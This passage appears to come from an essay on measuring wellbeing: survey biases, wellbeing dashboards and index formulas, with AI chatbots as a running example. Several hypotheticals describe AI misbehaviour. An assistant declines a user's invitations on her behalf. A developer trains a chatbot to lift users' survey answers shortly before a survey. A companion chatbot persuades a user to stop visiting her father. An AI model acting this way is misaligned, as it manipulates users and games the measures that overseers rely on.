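For example, if 70% of people use the whole scale and a tenth of them say 10, while half of the other 30% do, then 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 22% of all answers will be 10. The model works backwards from the actual answers to estimate what everyone would have said on the full scale, using education to help predict who simplifies. It assumes that the two groups form their views of their lives in the same way and differ only in how they pick the number.

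When people simplify the scale, the average can change only slightly. In one simulation, a third of the people did this, and their answers averaged 6.8 when full-scale answers would have averaged 7.0. Comparisons between groups can be affected more. Earlier research had found that, after accounting for income, extra schooling did little for life satisfaction or even lowered it. Barrington-Leigh's correction overturned that result. A company that compared its less educated users with its more educated ones could make the same mistake.

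People who use all eleven numbers may still not space them evenly. Fabian et al. (2024) explain that much research labels each option by its rank and then treats the labels as ordinary numbers. Suppose two users of one chatbot answer 4 and 9, and two users of another both answer 6. The first pair has the higher average, 6.5 against 6. But if each step below 6 stands for twice as big a difference in people's lives as each step above it, the 4 is four units below a 6 and the 9 is only three units above, so the second pair is better off on average.

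Barrington-Leigh notes that analyses usually give similar results whether they treat the answers as evenly spaced or only as ranked, so the choice may not matter much in practice. People also seem to try to answer precisely. When a computer survey let them set a slider anywhere between 0 and 10 in steps of a tenth, many took the trouble to stop exactly on a whole or half number.

### Shortages and attention

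A more serious worry is that people's answers may depend largely on whichever shortage is most on their minds when they answer, such as a lack of money, time or company. This idea draws on several lines of research rather than one decisive experiment.

On one reading, attention distorts the answer. A woman with a deadline tomorrow rates her life a 4 because the deadline is all she can think about, although it is a small part of her life. On the other reading, the 4 is accurate because time is her binding constraint, the shortage that currently limits her most. More money or more friends would hardly help her until she has more time. If an assistant saves her two hours tonight and her answer jumps to 7, the survey exaggerates the benefit on the first reading, but on the second she really is that much better off.

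To find out what people think about when they answer questions about their wellbeing, Luhmann, Hawkley and Cacioppo (2014), in *Thinking About One's Subjective Well-Being*, asked them to list their thoughts afterwards. In one sample of 414 American adults, described in the World Database of Happiness' *Study Luhmann et al. (2014)*, people listed about three thoughts each and most often mentioned their career, family and romantic life. Money came up mostly in negative contexts and family mostly in positive ones.

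The result for money fits the idea that people notice what they lack. But people thought about good things more than bad ones overall, so shortages can't fully explain what comes to mind. The areas of life they mentioned most were also the most closely related to their happiness. This counts against severe distortion, since people seem to think mainly about things that matter to them. It isn't conclusive, because being unhappy may itself cause people to list gloomy thoughts.

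The reasons people give also depend on where they live and what is happening around them. *Burn or Balm?* asked university students during the COVID-19 pandemic to explain their life satisfaction. Of the 110 who were dissatisfied, 50% said they didn't feel productive and 42.7% missed seeing people in person. The 406 who were satisfied most often cited social support. In *Happy just because*, a study of three Indigenous societies, health accounted for 40.5% of the explanations given by the Tsimane' of the Bolivian Amazon. Among the Baka, health accounted for 20%, and about six in ten explanations were too general to name any area of life.

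The students' answers seem to identify a real limit on their happiness, because lockdowns had cut them off from other people. But everyone was also talking about isolation at the time, which would have brought it to mind even for students who weren't very lonely. We can't distinguish these explanations from a list of reasons, because a serious lack of contact would also be on students' minds.

### The focusing illusion

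The best-known evidence that attention misleads people comes from *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (Schkade and Kahneman, 1998), a survey of 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California. Some students rated their own lives from −5 to +5, while others estimated how satisfied a student like themselves would be at one of the other universities.

Students in the Midwest and California both expected Californians to be more satisfied with their lives. Midwesterners predicted a gap of 0.57 points and Californians 0.64, but the gap in the students' ratings of their own lives was 0.01. Californians were about 4 points more satisfied with their winters, but this made no difference to how they rated their lives as a whole. Schkade and Kahneman call the mistaken prediction a focusing illusion, in which people who judge a whole while attending to one part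 give that part too much weight.

Students made the mistake in their predictions about someone else, although researchers often cite the study as a reason to distrust happiness surveys. Students who rated their own lives seem not to have given the weather too much weight. Schkade and Kahneman told half of all participants that the survey was about the effect of climate, and this mild prompt didn't lead people to give climate more weight. They also point out that the problem is less severe when people focus on something that really is important. Students rated climate as one of the less important parts of life, but most people wouldn't rate time or friends that low.

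The illusion is a bigger problem for a question such as "How much has this assistant improved your life?" To answer, a user has to imagine her life without the assistant while her attention is on it, much like a student in Ohio imagining California. A researcher can avoid this by asking how satisfied she is with her life, without mentioning the assistant, and comparing her answer with those of similar people who don't have one.

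Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2006), in *Would You Be Happier If You Were Richer?*, found the same kind of mistake about money. They asked working women how much of the previous day they had spent in a bad mood, and how much of a day they thought people in various circumstances would spend in one.

| Household income | Time in a bad mood, predicted | Time in a bad mood, reported |
|---|---|---|
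| Under $20,000 | 58% | 32% |
| Over $100,000 | 26% | 20% |

The women greatly overestimated how much poverty worsened people's moods, although each figure for reported mood rests on only about 60 women. Kahneman and colleagues argued that the life-satisfaction question itself causes a milder form of the illusion, by prompting people to compare their income with other people's. Among 745 women in Ohio, income had a correlation of 0.32 with life satisfaction, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, but only 0.06 with how happy the women had felt during the previous day, averaged over everything they did.

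The life-satisfaction answers were not necessarily wrong. A woman who wants financial security and has it may rightly judge that her life is going well, even if her days are no more cheerful than anyone else's. The 0.32 may be the more relevant figure on a desire account of wellbeing, and the 0.06 on a hedonist account. Later research has also found a clearer link between income and daily feelings. In a 2023 paper with Matthew Killingsworth and Barbara Mellers, Kahneman accepted that happiness in the moment rises with income for most people.

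### Does the order of questions change the answer?

Researchers can test for distortion directly by changing what people are thinking about without changing their lives. The simplest way is to change the order of the questions. In 1988 Fritz Strack and two colleagues asked students how happy they were and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The correlation between the answers was close to zero when the happiness question came first and, according to Kahneman and colleagues, 0.66 when the dating question came first. Being asked about dating first apparently led students to give it much more weight when judging their happiness.

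Schwarz and Strack (1999) built a general theory on results like this. They argue that people construct reports of their wellbeing on the spot from whatever information is accessible, rather than reporting a stable inner state. The same memory can raise or lower a person's rating, depending on how they use it. A woman who remembers a lovely holiday as part of her life will rate her life higher, but if she compares the present with that holiday, the present will look worse.

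The strong version of the theory has not held up well. If it is right, survey answers would be poor evidence about anyone's life, since a chatbot could raise the score just by being pleasant for the five minutes before the question. On his blog, Replication Index, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack cites a 2005 meta-analysis he wrote with Shigehiro Oishi, which found that earlier questions had only a small and inconsistent effect on life-satisfaction answers. Schimmack is citing his own work against a rival theory, but a large independent project, *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), reached a similar result. It repeated a related experiment that asked about people's romantic relationships instead of their dates. Putting the relationship question first did not strengthen its link with life satisfaction, and if anything slightly weakened it.

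Another well-known claim was that people rate their lives higher on sunny days. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless tested this in 2013 using answers from more than a million Americans. Most weather conditions had no detectable relationship with life satisfaction, and the few relationships they found were very small.

Question order can have large effects. The economist Angus Deaton studied Gallup's daily polls of Americans during the financial crisis that began in 2008. Asking people about politics first lowered their ratings of their own lives by more than the crisis did at its worst. Most of the effect went away when Gallup added a question about people's personal lives between the political questions and the life rating. *How happy are you?*, by Tauseef, Lambrecht and colleagues, describes a national phone survey in Myanmar that randomly placed the happiness questions at the beginning or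 end of the interview. The share of people who said they were happy was 7 percentage points higher when the questions came at the end.

These findings are compatible because they concern different effects. The dating study and its successors tested whether a question about one part of life makes that part dominate the answer, and in larger studies it mostly doesn't. Deaton and the Myanmar team found that a survey's layout can raise or lower everyone's answers together. Such a shift invalidates a comparison between this year's survey and last year's if the question order has changed. It matters much less in an experiment where people with and without a chatbot answer the same questions in the same order, because both groups' answers shift.

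The day of the week has a similar effect. *The temporal dynamics of the association between daily physical activity* followed people's life satisfaction for a year and found that they rated it higher at weekends than on Mondays, and highest on Saturdays. A person's life as a whole changes very little between Saturday and Monday, so the ratings must partly reflect passing mood.

People's answers to questions about their happiness reflect much more than their mood. *Charting the internal landscape* asked 811 American women how they felt when they thought about the main areas of their lives. Those feelings predicted the women's life satisfaction better than their feelings during recent activities did. They also predicted how satisfied the women had been at an earlier date, which would be surprising if people based their answers only on what had just happened.

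Attention distorts answers, but usually only modestly unless the survey itself steers people towards a topic. This makes the binding-constraint reading more plausible without proving it. A proper test would relieve different shortages for randomly chosen people, then check whether each person's answer rises most when she gets what she was shortest of, and whether the rise lasts. For example, if time is a woman's binding constraint, an assistant that saves her two hours a day should raise her life satisfaction more than a gift of money would, and the difference should still be there months later.

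### Whose life, and over what period

Even a person who answers carefully has to interpret the question. She could rate today, this year or her whole life, and she could count only herself or include her family. *What Do Happiness Data Mean?* (Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues, 2021) found that researchers make different assumptions about how people interpret such questions, sometimes for the same survey.

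Estimates of the cost of unemployment depend on what period people describe when they report their wellbeing. Economists often estimate this cost by working out how large a loss of income would reduce reported wellbeing as much as losing a job does. Suppose that loss is $20,000. If people's answers describe only the current year, a year of unemployment is equivalent to losing $20,000 once. If their answers describe their whole lives, it is equivalent to losing $20,000 every year, or $200,000 over a decade.

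Benjamin and colleagues asked each of about 3,000 Americans one of eight wellbeing questions, then asked how much weight they had put on different areas of life, periods of time and groups of people when answering. On the standard questions about happiness and life satisfaction, people thought mostly about the present but also considered the past and future. They gave the most weight to themselves, then to their immediate family, and less to people further away.

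Whether a chatbot seems to help or harm can depend on how much weight people give their family's wellbeing when they answer. A woman who talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening might feel 2 points better off because of it, while her husband feels 3 points worse off. If she gives his wellbeing half as much weight as her own, her answer reflects a net gain of 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5. If she gives it equal weight, her answer reflects a net loss of 1.

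Small changes in wording changed these weights a lot. When the question asked about "family" rather than "personal" well-being, people put much more weight on their families. When asked to rate their "overall personal well-being", they came closest to considering only themselves and the present. A company that used this wording would probably miss harm to a user's husband and harm that appears later.

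When interpreting the questions, women and unemployed people focused more on the present and their immediate families, while men and people with jobs gave relatively more weight to their whole lives and to people outside the family. Two groups' scores could therefore differ partly because the groups understood the questions differently.

People may not know how they arrived at an answer about their happiness. Benjamin and colleagues partly address this doubt by comparing the weights people reported for areas of life with the trade-offs people made in an earlier study of hypothetical choices. The two were correlated, which suggests that people were not simply inventing reasons afterwards.

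### Whether people say what they feel

People can know how they feel and still report a different number on a survey. Andreoni, Bernheim and Jia (2024) tested for this in *Do People Report Happiness Accurately?* They asked people in relationships to imagine a breakup and rate how happy they would feel two months later, from 1 to 7. They also asked what number these people would report if they were surveyed at that time.

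On average, people said they would report being 0.57 points happier than they would feel. About half expected to overstate their happiness, and 13% to understate it. The gap was similar after the death of a loved one, at 0.49 points, but only 0.01 points after a promotion.

Asking both questions together might have encouraged people to give two different answers, so Andreoni and colleagues randomised the order and also compared only each person's first answer. In that comparison, the gap for breakups was larger, at 0.73. People who had recently been through a breakup said they would have overstated their happiness by about the same amount, though there were only 90 of them.

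Nobody can check these answers against people's true feelings, so the researchers tested the method on coin tosses. They asked 202 people to toss a coin ten times and report the number of heads, and paid them ten cents for each head they reported. The average report was 5.59, when honest reports would have averaged about 5. The researchers then described the task to another 212 people, who said they would report 5.57 heads on average. This second group predicted the amount of lying almost exactly, though exaggerating for a few cents is not quite the same as hiding grief.

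If everyone overstated their happiness by half a point, the error would cancel out when two groups were compared, but an overstatement that follows breakups and not promotions doesn't cancel out. Suppose a companion chatbot contributes to some breakups, and each one makes the user 2 points less happy. If she overstates her happiness by 0.57 points afterward, the survey will show a loss of only 1.43. Some of her other gains and losses would show up in full, so the survey would make the chatbot look better than it is.

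### Relief tonight, fewer friends next year

These weaknesses matter most when a chatbot helps at once but does harm gradually. For example, a teacher with no free evenings gets an assistant that plans her lessons and answers her email, and that night she has two hours to herself. Over the following year she sees less of her friends, partly because she used to plan lessons with two of them, and partly because the assistant now politely declines invitations for her. No study has followed this sequence and the numbers are invented, so we infer what different measures would record, using research on how people answer.

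Suppose her free time deserves a score of 3 out of 10 before she gets the assistant and 7 afterwards, while the score her friendships deserve falls from 8 to 4 over the year. If her answer correctly reports her worst shortage, it equals the lower of the two scores. Suppose instead that attention distorts her answer, so that she gives time 80% of the weight because she is thinking about it, even though the two areas matter equally. Her answer before she gets the assistant is then 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.

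| | Before | Tonight | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free time | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Friendships | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Her answer, if it reports her worst shortage | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Her answer, if thinking about time distorts it | 4 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Her life, if both areas really matter equally | 5.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Meetings with friends per month | 4 | 4 | 1 |

A survey taken tonight shows a large improvement under either explanation, and she really is better off tonight. A survey a year later would not, on its own, show which explanation is right. If her answer is distorted, it has risen from 4 to 6.4, although her life is no better than when she started. If lack of time really was what limited her wellbeing, her answer has correctly risen from 3 to 4, and the assistant has done her a little good despite the lost friendships.

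The count of meetings would have fallen well before the end of the year, which makes it useful even if her answers are perfectly accurate. An answer that reports only her worst shortage stays at 7 while her friendships slip from 8 to 7, because free time is still at least as scarce. It starts to fall only when friendship becomes what she lacks most, and by then some of her friends may have stopped inviting her.

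But the count can't measure how much the loss matters to her. It would have fallen just as far if she had dropped three dull evenings a month and kept the one she looked forward to.

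## How economists choose the indicators on a wellbeing dashboard

A person's answers about her life and a count of her evenings with friends each leave something out. Economists who compare countries have long faced this problem, because for decades they relied mostly on gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. Simon Kuznets, who helped design the first national accounts, warned that people could learn little about a nation's welfare from its income, but governments and journalists still came to treat GDP as a measure of progress.

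Like the count of searches that misled Bing's managers, GDP rises with activity, including activity that only makes up for something going wrong. Drivers stuck in traffic, for example, add to GDP by burning more petrol. GDP also leaves out most of the unpaid work people do for each other. If a man who looks after his mother hires a carer for her and takes a job, GDP rises by the value of both jobs, even if his mother preferred the old arrangement. Burger, Courchesne and colleagues add in *Using Subjective Well-Being as a Headline Indicator in Dashboards* (2026) that GDP per person doesn't show who gets the gains from growth.

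Free digital services are another gap in GDP, as the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026) points out. If a student drops her Spanish tutor for a free chatbot, GDP may fall even though she learns just as much. The group calls it myopic to judge artificial intelligence by its contribution to GDP alone. It wants governments to publish other measures while keeping GDP, which comes out every quarter and lets people compare countries and years at a glance.

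### Speed and fuel

In 2008 the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, asked the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead a commission on how to measure progress. Their 2009 report recommended that statisticians pay less attention to production and more to people's wellbeing, using both objective and subjective indicators. Stiglitz argued more bluntly against relying on a single number in *GDP Fetishism* (2009), writing that it should have been obvious that GDP could not summarise everything.

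The commission compared its approach to a car's instruments. A driver needs to know her speed and how much fuel she has left, and a meter that added the two together would be useless. A car doing 60 miles an hour with 40 litres in the tank would get the same score, 100, as a car doing 95 with 5 litres left.

In the commission's comparison, speed stood for how well people live now, and fuel for whether they can go on living that way. It supports keeping those two measures separate, though people often cite it as an argument for dashboards in general. Whether it is wrong to add up different parts of a person's present life, such as her health and her friendships, is a separate question that depends on whether anyone can find defensible weights for them.

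The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Quality of life assessment is too important to be left to economists* criticises the commission for failing to connect wellbeing with sustainability, and calls this the report's weakest feature. The criticism has some force. A car usually burns more fuel per mile when it goes faster, so a driver can't tell from separate speed and fuel dials whether she has enough fuel to get home at her current speed. Similarly, if a chatbot user feels better every night while her friendships weaken, separate measures of her mood and her friendships won't show whether the first change is causing the second.

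### The United Nations' 31 indicators

The most ambitious recent dashboard is the UN group's, which has 31 indicators in four categories. The last column of this table marks the indicators that depend on people's feelings or opinions.

| Group | Number | What the indicators cover | Feelings or opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in conflict, discrimination, violence by partners, greenhouse gases, biodiversity | Feeling discriminated against |
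| Current wellbeing | 14 | Income, work, health, education, safety, life satisfaction, loneliness, public services, air and water | Life satisfaction, loneliness, feeling safe after dark, satisfaction with public services |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Inequality of wealth and income, poverty, women's pay, rural roads, overlapping deprivations | None |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Produced capital, young people without work or training, early deaths, trust, confidence in the civil service, natural assets | Trust in other people, confidence in the civil service |

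By this count, seven of the 31 are at least partly subjective, but only two, life satisfaction and loneliness, concern how people's own lives feel to them overall or from day to day. None of the equity indicators covers inequality in life satisfaction. A country where everyone rates their life a 6 would have the same life satisfaction score as one where half the people say 9 and half say 3.

The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP looked for indicators that are relevant to policy, easy to understand and measured by internationally agreed methods. It preferred figures that statisticians publish regularly, that cover most of the world's population, and that can be broken down by characteristics such as sex or region. Close to half of its indicators came from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which means many governments already collect them. People the group consulted had warned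 it against politically sensitive indicators, and against making the dashboard so complicated that everyone would go back to GDP.

These rules are sensible, but they favour things that are already easy to count, the same bias that leads companies to measure time on a site. The group uses homicides to represent crime as a whole, although it notes that theft is the bigger problem in many places. It also accepts that loneliness is only one part of social cohesion, and that its indicators don't fully cover mental health. Some of the chosen indicators also lack complete or recent data. Only 18% of countries have data on satisfaction with public services, and in early 2026 the latest figures for air pollution in cities were from 2019.

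The group left out what it calls enablers, such as good governance and technological capacity, because it wanted to measure only outcomes. Burger and colleagues, by contrast, treat income as a condition for a good life and a person's own appreciation of her life as the outcome. On that view, most of the UN's 14 indicators of current wellbeing describe conditions. An objective list theorist would agree with the UN that at least some of them, such as health and education, are outcomes.

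The UN group recommended developing a few headline measures for cases where some indicators rise and others fall. Its members also disagreed about which measure to use, so they described two possibilities. The first adjusts average household income for inequality. The second also reduces the figure where health, the environment or other aspects of life fall short of a benchmark. Both start from income, even though the group's purpose was to get beyond an economic measure, and neither is based mainly on life satisfaction.

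The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, influenced the UN's design. The OECD's framework covers eleven areas of present life, including housing and work-life balance, and four kinds of resources for the future. The UN group's sustainability indicators are organised similarly but add institutions as a resource. The OECD did not choose a headline indicator either.

Britain's Office for National Statistics built its national dashboard after asking the public what mattered to them. A 2023 revision gave it about 60 indicators in ten areas. It covers feelings more fully than the UN's dashboard, with separate questions on how satisfied people are with their lives, whether they find what they do worthwhile, and how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday. A dashboard for Britain doesn't need the UN's count of deaths in conflict. The makers of a chatbot dashboard would likewise have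 to decide which indicators suit everyone and which suit only some groups, such as students or lonely people.

### Three questions in a minute

Most people who want subjective indicators have room for only a few questions. In its 2025 guidelines, the OECD recommends a core set of three, which take about 60 seconds to answer. There is one for each of the kinds of self-report that it distinguishes:

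- Life evaluation, a person's verdict on her life: the familiar life-satisfaction question.
- Eudaimonia, a sense of meaning and purpose: how far people feel that "the things you do in your life are worthwhile".
- Affect, or feelings: how much pain people have felt on average over the past seven days.

All three use a scale from 0 to 10, but a high score on the pain question is bad. If a survey has room for only one question, the OECD recommends asking about life satisfaction.

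Pain is a surprising choice to represent feelings, since it leaves out joy, boredom and most of what makes one day better than another. The question covers psychological as well as physical pain because researchers broadly agree that the two can't be cleanly separated. To get into the core set, a question had to be short and statistically sound, fit existing practice, and predict something useful to policymakers that the other two questions didn't.

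A separate, longer set of questions asks how happy, worried, calm or sad people felt yesterday. The OECD says this set is unsuitable for surveys of fewer than 2,000 people and ideally needs at least 5,000. Any one person's yesterday may have been unusual, and it takes a large sample to average out such days. A trial with a few hundred chatbot users could reduce this problem by asking the same people on many different days.

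The three kinds of wellbeing can diverge. Someone caring for a sick parent may feel exhausted every day, find the work deeply worthwhile, and give her life a middling score. *A multidimensional understanding of prosperity and well-being at country level* compared countries and found that feelings and a sense of purpose were both more likely than life satisfaction to contain information that economic indicators miss. The UN dashboard includes a life evaluation and one feeling, loneliness, but no measure of purpose.

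Economists have not even settled on which life evaluation to use. The UN group calls its indicator life satisfaction but measures it with Cantril's ladder, which asks people to imagine a ladder running from the worst possible life for them to the best, and to say which step they are on. *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures* names the ladder, life satisfaction and happiness as the leading candidates, and reports that it is still uncertain which is best. In a 2024 experiment, August Nilsson and colleagues found that the image of a ladder made people think more about power and wealth.

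The standard wellbeing questions are weakest on relationships, the part of life that a companion chatbot is most likely to change. Smith, Frieling and colleagues (2025), in *Globally inclusive measures of subjective well-being*, list several things that current questions capture poorly, including people's feelings in relation to others and the quality of their relationships. For most of the questions that might fill these gaps, they found only limited evidence that people answer consistently or that the questions measure what they are supposed to.

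### Getting used to hardship

The classic objection to relying on how people feel is adaptation, the tendency to get used to one's circumstances. In 1985 Sen argued that a landless labourer, an overworked servant or a subjugated housewife may have adjusted to a hard life and so report being fairly content. A government that looked only at survey answers would conclude that they needed no help. Conversely, high achievers can report low wellbeing because they expect so much.

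Burger and colleagues reply that this may matter less in practice than in theory. Homeless people usually report lower wellbeing than others, though not in every culture or about every part of their lives. If people adapted completely, average wellbeing would not change over time, yet in many countries it does. Burger and colleagues also think it is paternalistic to insist that people in hard circumstances should be unhappy, and mention religious ascetics who live on alms.

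The ascetic is a poor answer to Sen's example, however, because he chose his life and the subjugated housewife probably didn't choose hers. The important question seems to be whether a person would want something better if she thought she could have it. Her high rating may be accurate if she has stopped minding a loss and would not reverse it, but if she has only given up hope, she is worse off than her rating indicates.

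How far people adapt also depends on what has happened to them. In 2008, Andrew Clark and colleagues used German surveys that followed the same people for years and found that life satisfaction recovered after divorce or the death of a spouse, but that men who stayed unemployed hardly adapted. Adding a fixed amount to everyone's score therefore can't correct for adaptation, but surveys can still detect some lasting harm.

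Adaptation can hide benefits too. An assistant that handles a disabled man's paperwork might raise his life satisfaction for a few months, until he takes the help for granted and his ratings return to their earlier level. A yearly survey would then suggest that the assistant no longer does him any good. A record of the hours it saves him would show that the help continues, and a deactivation experiment could show how much he would miss it.

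### What the experts leave out

Objective indicators avoid this problem, but someone has to decide what to count and which direction is good. Burger and colleagues give the example of household spending, which can rise because food has become more expensive. On a dashboard, that could look like a better standard of living, even though the families are no better off and their life satisfaction might fall.

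The choice of indicators can also reflect who is choosing. Burger and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison of six alternatives to GDP, in which those created by governments, multinational companies and other powerful institutions ranked countries much as GDP did, while those created by academics and civil society groups differed more. Rich countries may be better to live in, so a ranking that resembles GDP's isn't necessarily biased. Still, a chatbot company that designs its own wellbeing dashboard will be tempted to fill it with indicators that rise with use.

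The best-known case of subjective and objective indicators moving in different directions is the happiness of American women. From the 1970s to the mid-2000s, women gained on men in pay and education, and had more control over whether and when to have children. In 2009 Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers reported that women's happiness had fallen over the same period, both in absolute terms and compared with men's. Women had started out happier than men but no longer were by the end. Anyone choosing objective indicators in 1970 would probably have expected women to become happier.

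One explanation is that the usual indicators missed a rise in women's total working hours. Burger and colleagues mention the idea that women took on paid jobs while still doing most of the housework. Experts would then have counted the higher earnings and overlooked the longer hours. But Stevenson and Wolfers doubted this explanation, because time-use records showed total work falling by similar amounts for women and men. Happiness had also fallen among women who stayed at home.

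Women's standards may have risen instead. A woman in 1972 might have compared her life with those of other housewives, and a woman in 2006 with those of her male colleagues. The woman in 2006 could then be better off in her own judgment and still give a lower answer. Or women in the 1970s may have felt more pressure to say they were happy, in which case part of the fall comes from more honest answers. As Burger and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows the exact reasons.

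These explanations call for different responses. If women were overworked, they needed shorter hours or help with the housework. If their standards had risen, the lower scores may have been a side effect of progress, and a government that tried to restore the old scores by lowering women's expectations would have harmed them. Economists could see that there was something to explain only because they had measures of both pay and education, which improved steadily, and happiness, which declined. Having both kinds of indicator doesn't settle which explanation is right.

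### Should life satisfaction be the goal?

Some economists think governments should treat people's own evaluations of their lives as the final measure. In *A happy choice*, Frijters, Clark and colleagues (2020) argue that wellbeing should be the goal of government and that measuring it this way respects citizens' political agency. Richard Layard, a co-author, has long argued that people value income, health and even freedom because these make them happier, but want happiness for its own sake.

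A single goal makes very different policies comparable. Supporters often count in wellbeing-years, or WELLBYs. One WELLBY is one extra point of life satisfaction, on the scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. Suppose a council can afford either a befriending scheme that would raise the satisfaction of 100 lonely people by half a point for a year, or a training course that would raise the satisfaction of 20 unemployed people by one point for two years. The scheme would produce 50 WELLBYs and the course 40. A dashboard would show less loneliness in one case and less unemployment in the other, and the council would still have to decide which mattered more. Britain's Treasury already gives its officials guidance on using life satisfaction in this way.

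Benjamin, Cooper and two colleagues replied in the same journal. They agreed that governments should collect people's reports of their wellbeing, and said these reports were a valuable complement to economic indicators but not yet ready to compete with them. They worried mainly that no single question captures everything people care about.

Economists have chosen indicators partly by drawing on an experiment that Benjamin and colleagues published in 2012. Participants imagined pairs of options, such as a job with more pay and one with more time for sleep, and said which they would choose and which would give them greater wellbeing. The two answers usually matched. When they didn't, the differences followed a pattern, and people's expectations about other aspects of their lives, including their sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and family's happiness, helped explain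 their choices.

Mistaken beliefs about what brings happiness, like the students' beliefs about California, can't explain the gap by themselves, though a supporter of life satisfaction might point to them. Someone who wrongly believes that a bigger salary will make her happier should predict that it will and choose it. These participants sometimes knowingly picked the option they expected to leave them less happy. Temptation could account for some of these choices, but it is hard to see how it would lead someone to put her family's happiness before her own.

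The experiment used imagined choices, but the two answers usually agreed, which also suggests that wellbeing questions capture much of what people want. That may be enough for judging a policy or a chatbot, if someone also checks for what the questions miss. The agreement is less reassuring if life satisfaction becomes the only goal. A companion chatbot that persuaded a woman to stop visiting her difficult father might raise her life satisfaction, and so count as a success, even if she would never have agreed to that trade beforehand.

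### A headline within the dashboard

Burger and colleagues take a position between the two. They want each dashboard to have life satisfaction as its single headline indicator, with the conditions for a good life, such as income and social relationships, listed underneath. They think current dashboards overwhelm people with figures and let politicians pick the ones that suit them. A headline indicator would make selective picking harder, because a minister who boasted about rising incomes would also have to explain any fall in life satisfaction.

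Burger and colleagues do not want life satisfaction to be the only target, so conditions such as unemployment would remain important. Life satisfaction can take years to respond to a policy, and so many other things affect it that the cause of a change is often unclear. A labour market reform should affect the unemployment rate first. They would also keep separate indicators for sustainability and inclusion, because life satisfaction can rise while a country ruins its environment or leaves some people far behind.

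This partly addresses the worry about comprehensiveness, but the headline indicator could itself become a target. Burger and colleagues say there is no evidence that people answer dishonestly to influence policy, but a company could influence the answers more directly. If the press judged chatbots by their users' life satisfaction, a developer could train its chatbot to remind users, shortly before a survey, how well their lives were going.

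Burger and colleagues would also use statistics to find which conditions go with higher life satisfaction, and let the results guide which indicators to include on the dashboard and how much weight to give each one. This would correct experts' wrong guesses, but it would also make the dashboard vulnerable to adaptation again. If people get used to seeing less of their friends, the data will show only a weak link between friendship and life satisfaction. Economists could then drop the count of evenings with friends as unimportant, even though it was meant to catch a loss that people had stopped reporting.

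## From many indicators to one verdict

A country can publish a dashboard and let people argue about it for years. A company with two versions of an assistant has to release one of them. Imagine that it has tried both on randomly chosen users for six months and turned the results into scores from 0 (worst) to 1 (best):

| | Mood | Task success | Learning | Social contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
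| Version B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

People using version A are more cheerful, get more done and learn more, but they spend much less time with other people. The dashboard shows these differences, but it doesn't determine which version to release.

The choice would be easy if one version dominated the other, meaning that it did at least as well on every indicator and better on at least one. If A had scored 0.6 or more on social contact, it would dominate B, and nobody would need to decide how much friendship matters compared with learning. But dominance becomes rarer as the dashboard grows. If each version were equally likely to score higher on any indicator, independently of the others, one version would win on all four indicators one time in eight. With 20 indicators, that would happen about once in 500,000 comparisons. Real indicators tend to move together, which makes dominance more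 likely than this, but teams will often have to choose without it.

### Adding and multiplying

The simplest way to get a verdict is to take the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean:

arithmetic mean = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄) / 4

Version A gets (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.65 and version B gets 0.60, so A wins. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the fourth root:

geometric mean = (*x*₁ × *x*₂ × *x*₃ × *x*₄)^(1/4)

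A's scores multiply to 0.1008, and the fourth root of that is about 0.56. B still gets 0.60, so now B wins. B also wins if the company goes back to the arithmetic mean but counts social contact twice, because A then gets (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 2 × 0.2) / 5 = 0.56.

The two formulas differ in how they trade one good for another. In the arithmetic mean the exchange rate is fixed, so a loss of 0.1 in social contact cancels out a gain of 0.1 in mood, whether the user has plenty of friends or hardly any. In the geometric mean, proportional changes cancel out. If A's social contact score halved from 0.2 to 0.1, A's mood score would have to double to make up for it, which is impossible for a score that is already 0.9.

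Decancq and Lugo (2008), in *Setting Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-being and Deprivation*, show that both formulas belong to one family:

index = (*w*₁*x*₁^β + *w*₂*x*₂^β + … )^(1/β)

Here the *w*s are weights that add up to one, and β controls how far a high score can make up for a low one. Setting β to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and letting it approach 0 gives the geometric mean. As β falls towards minus infinity, the index approaches the lowest score, like the answer of the teacher who reported only her worst shortage. With equal weights, the verdict on the two versions switches from A to B when β drops a little below 0.4, and a product team is unlikely to have an opinion about whether β should be 0.3 or 0.5.

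The choice of scale can also change the verdict. Suppose the social contact scores came from counting evenings with friends each month, with ten as the maximum, so that A's users averaged two and B's averaged six. If the company had made six the maximum, A would score 0.33 and B would score 1. The arithmetic mean would then favour B, by 0.70 to 0.68, with the same weights. The geometric mean would still favour B by the same proportion as before, because changing the maximum multiplies both versions' social contact scores by the same number. Decancq and Lugo cite a proof that the geometric mean is the only formula in this family with this property.

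But the geometric mean is very sensitive to where the scale starts. A single zero makes the whole index zero, so a user who saw no friends this month would score zero whether she was delighted or in despair.

### Why the Human Development Index changed its formula

The Human Development Index, the best-known composite index, combines life expectancy, schooling and the logarithm of income per person, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), which has published the index since 1990, averaged these components with an arithmetic mean until 2010, when it switched to the geometric mean. UNDP's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that under the new formula a high achievement in one area no longer makes up for a low one at a constant rate, and that a 1% fall in any component has the same effect on the total.

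*On Human Development Indicators* (Fleurbaey, 2018) defends the change as a preference for balanced development. Under the new formula, a country that grows rich from natural resources but neglects its schools and hospitals scores lower than a country with the same arithmetic mean and three similar scores. Version A has much the same profile as the resource-rich country.
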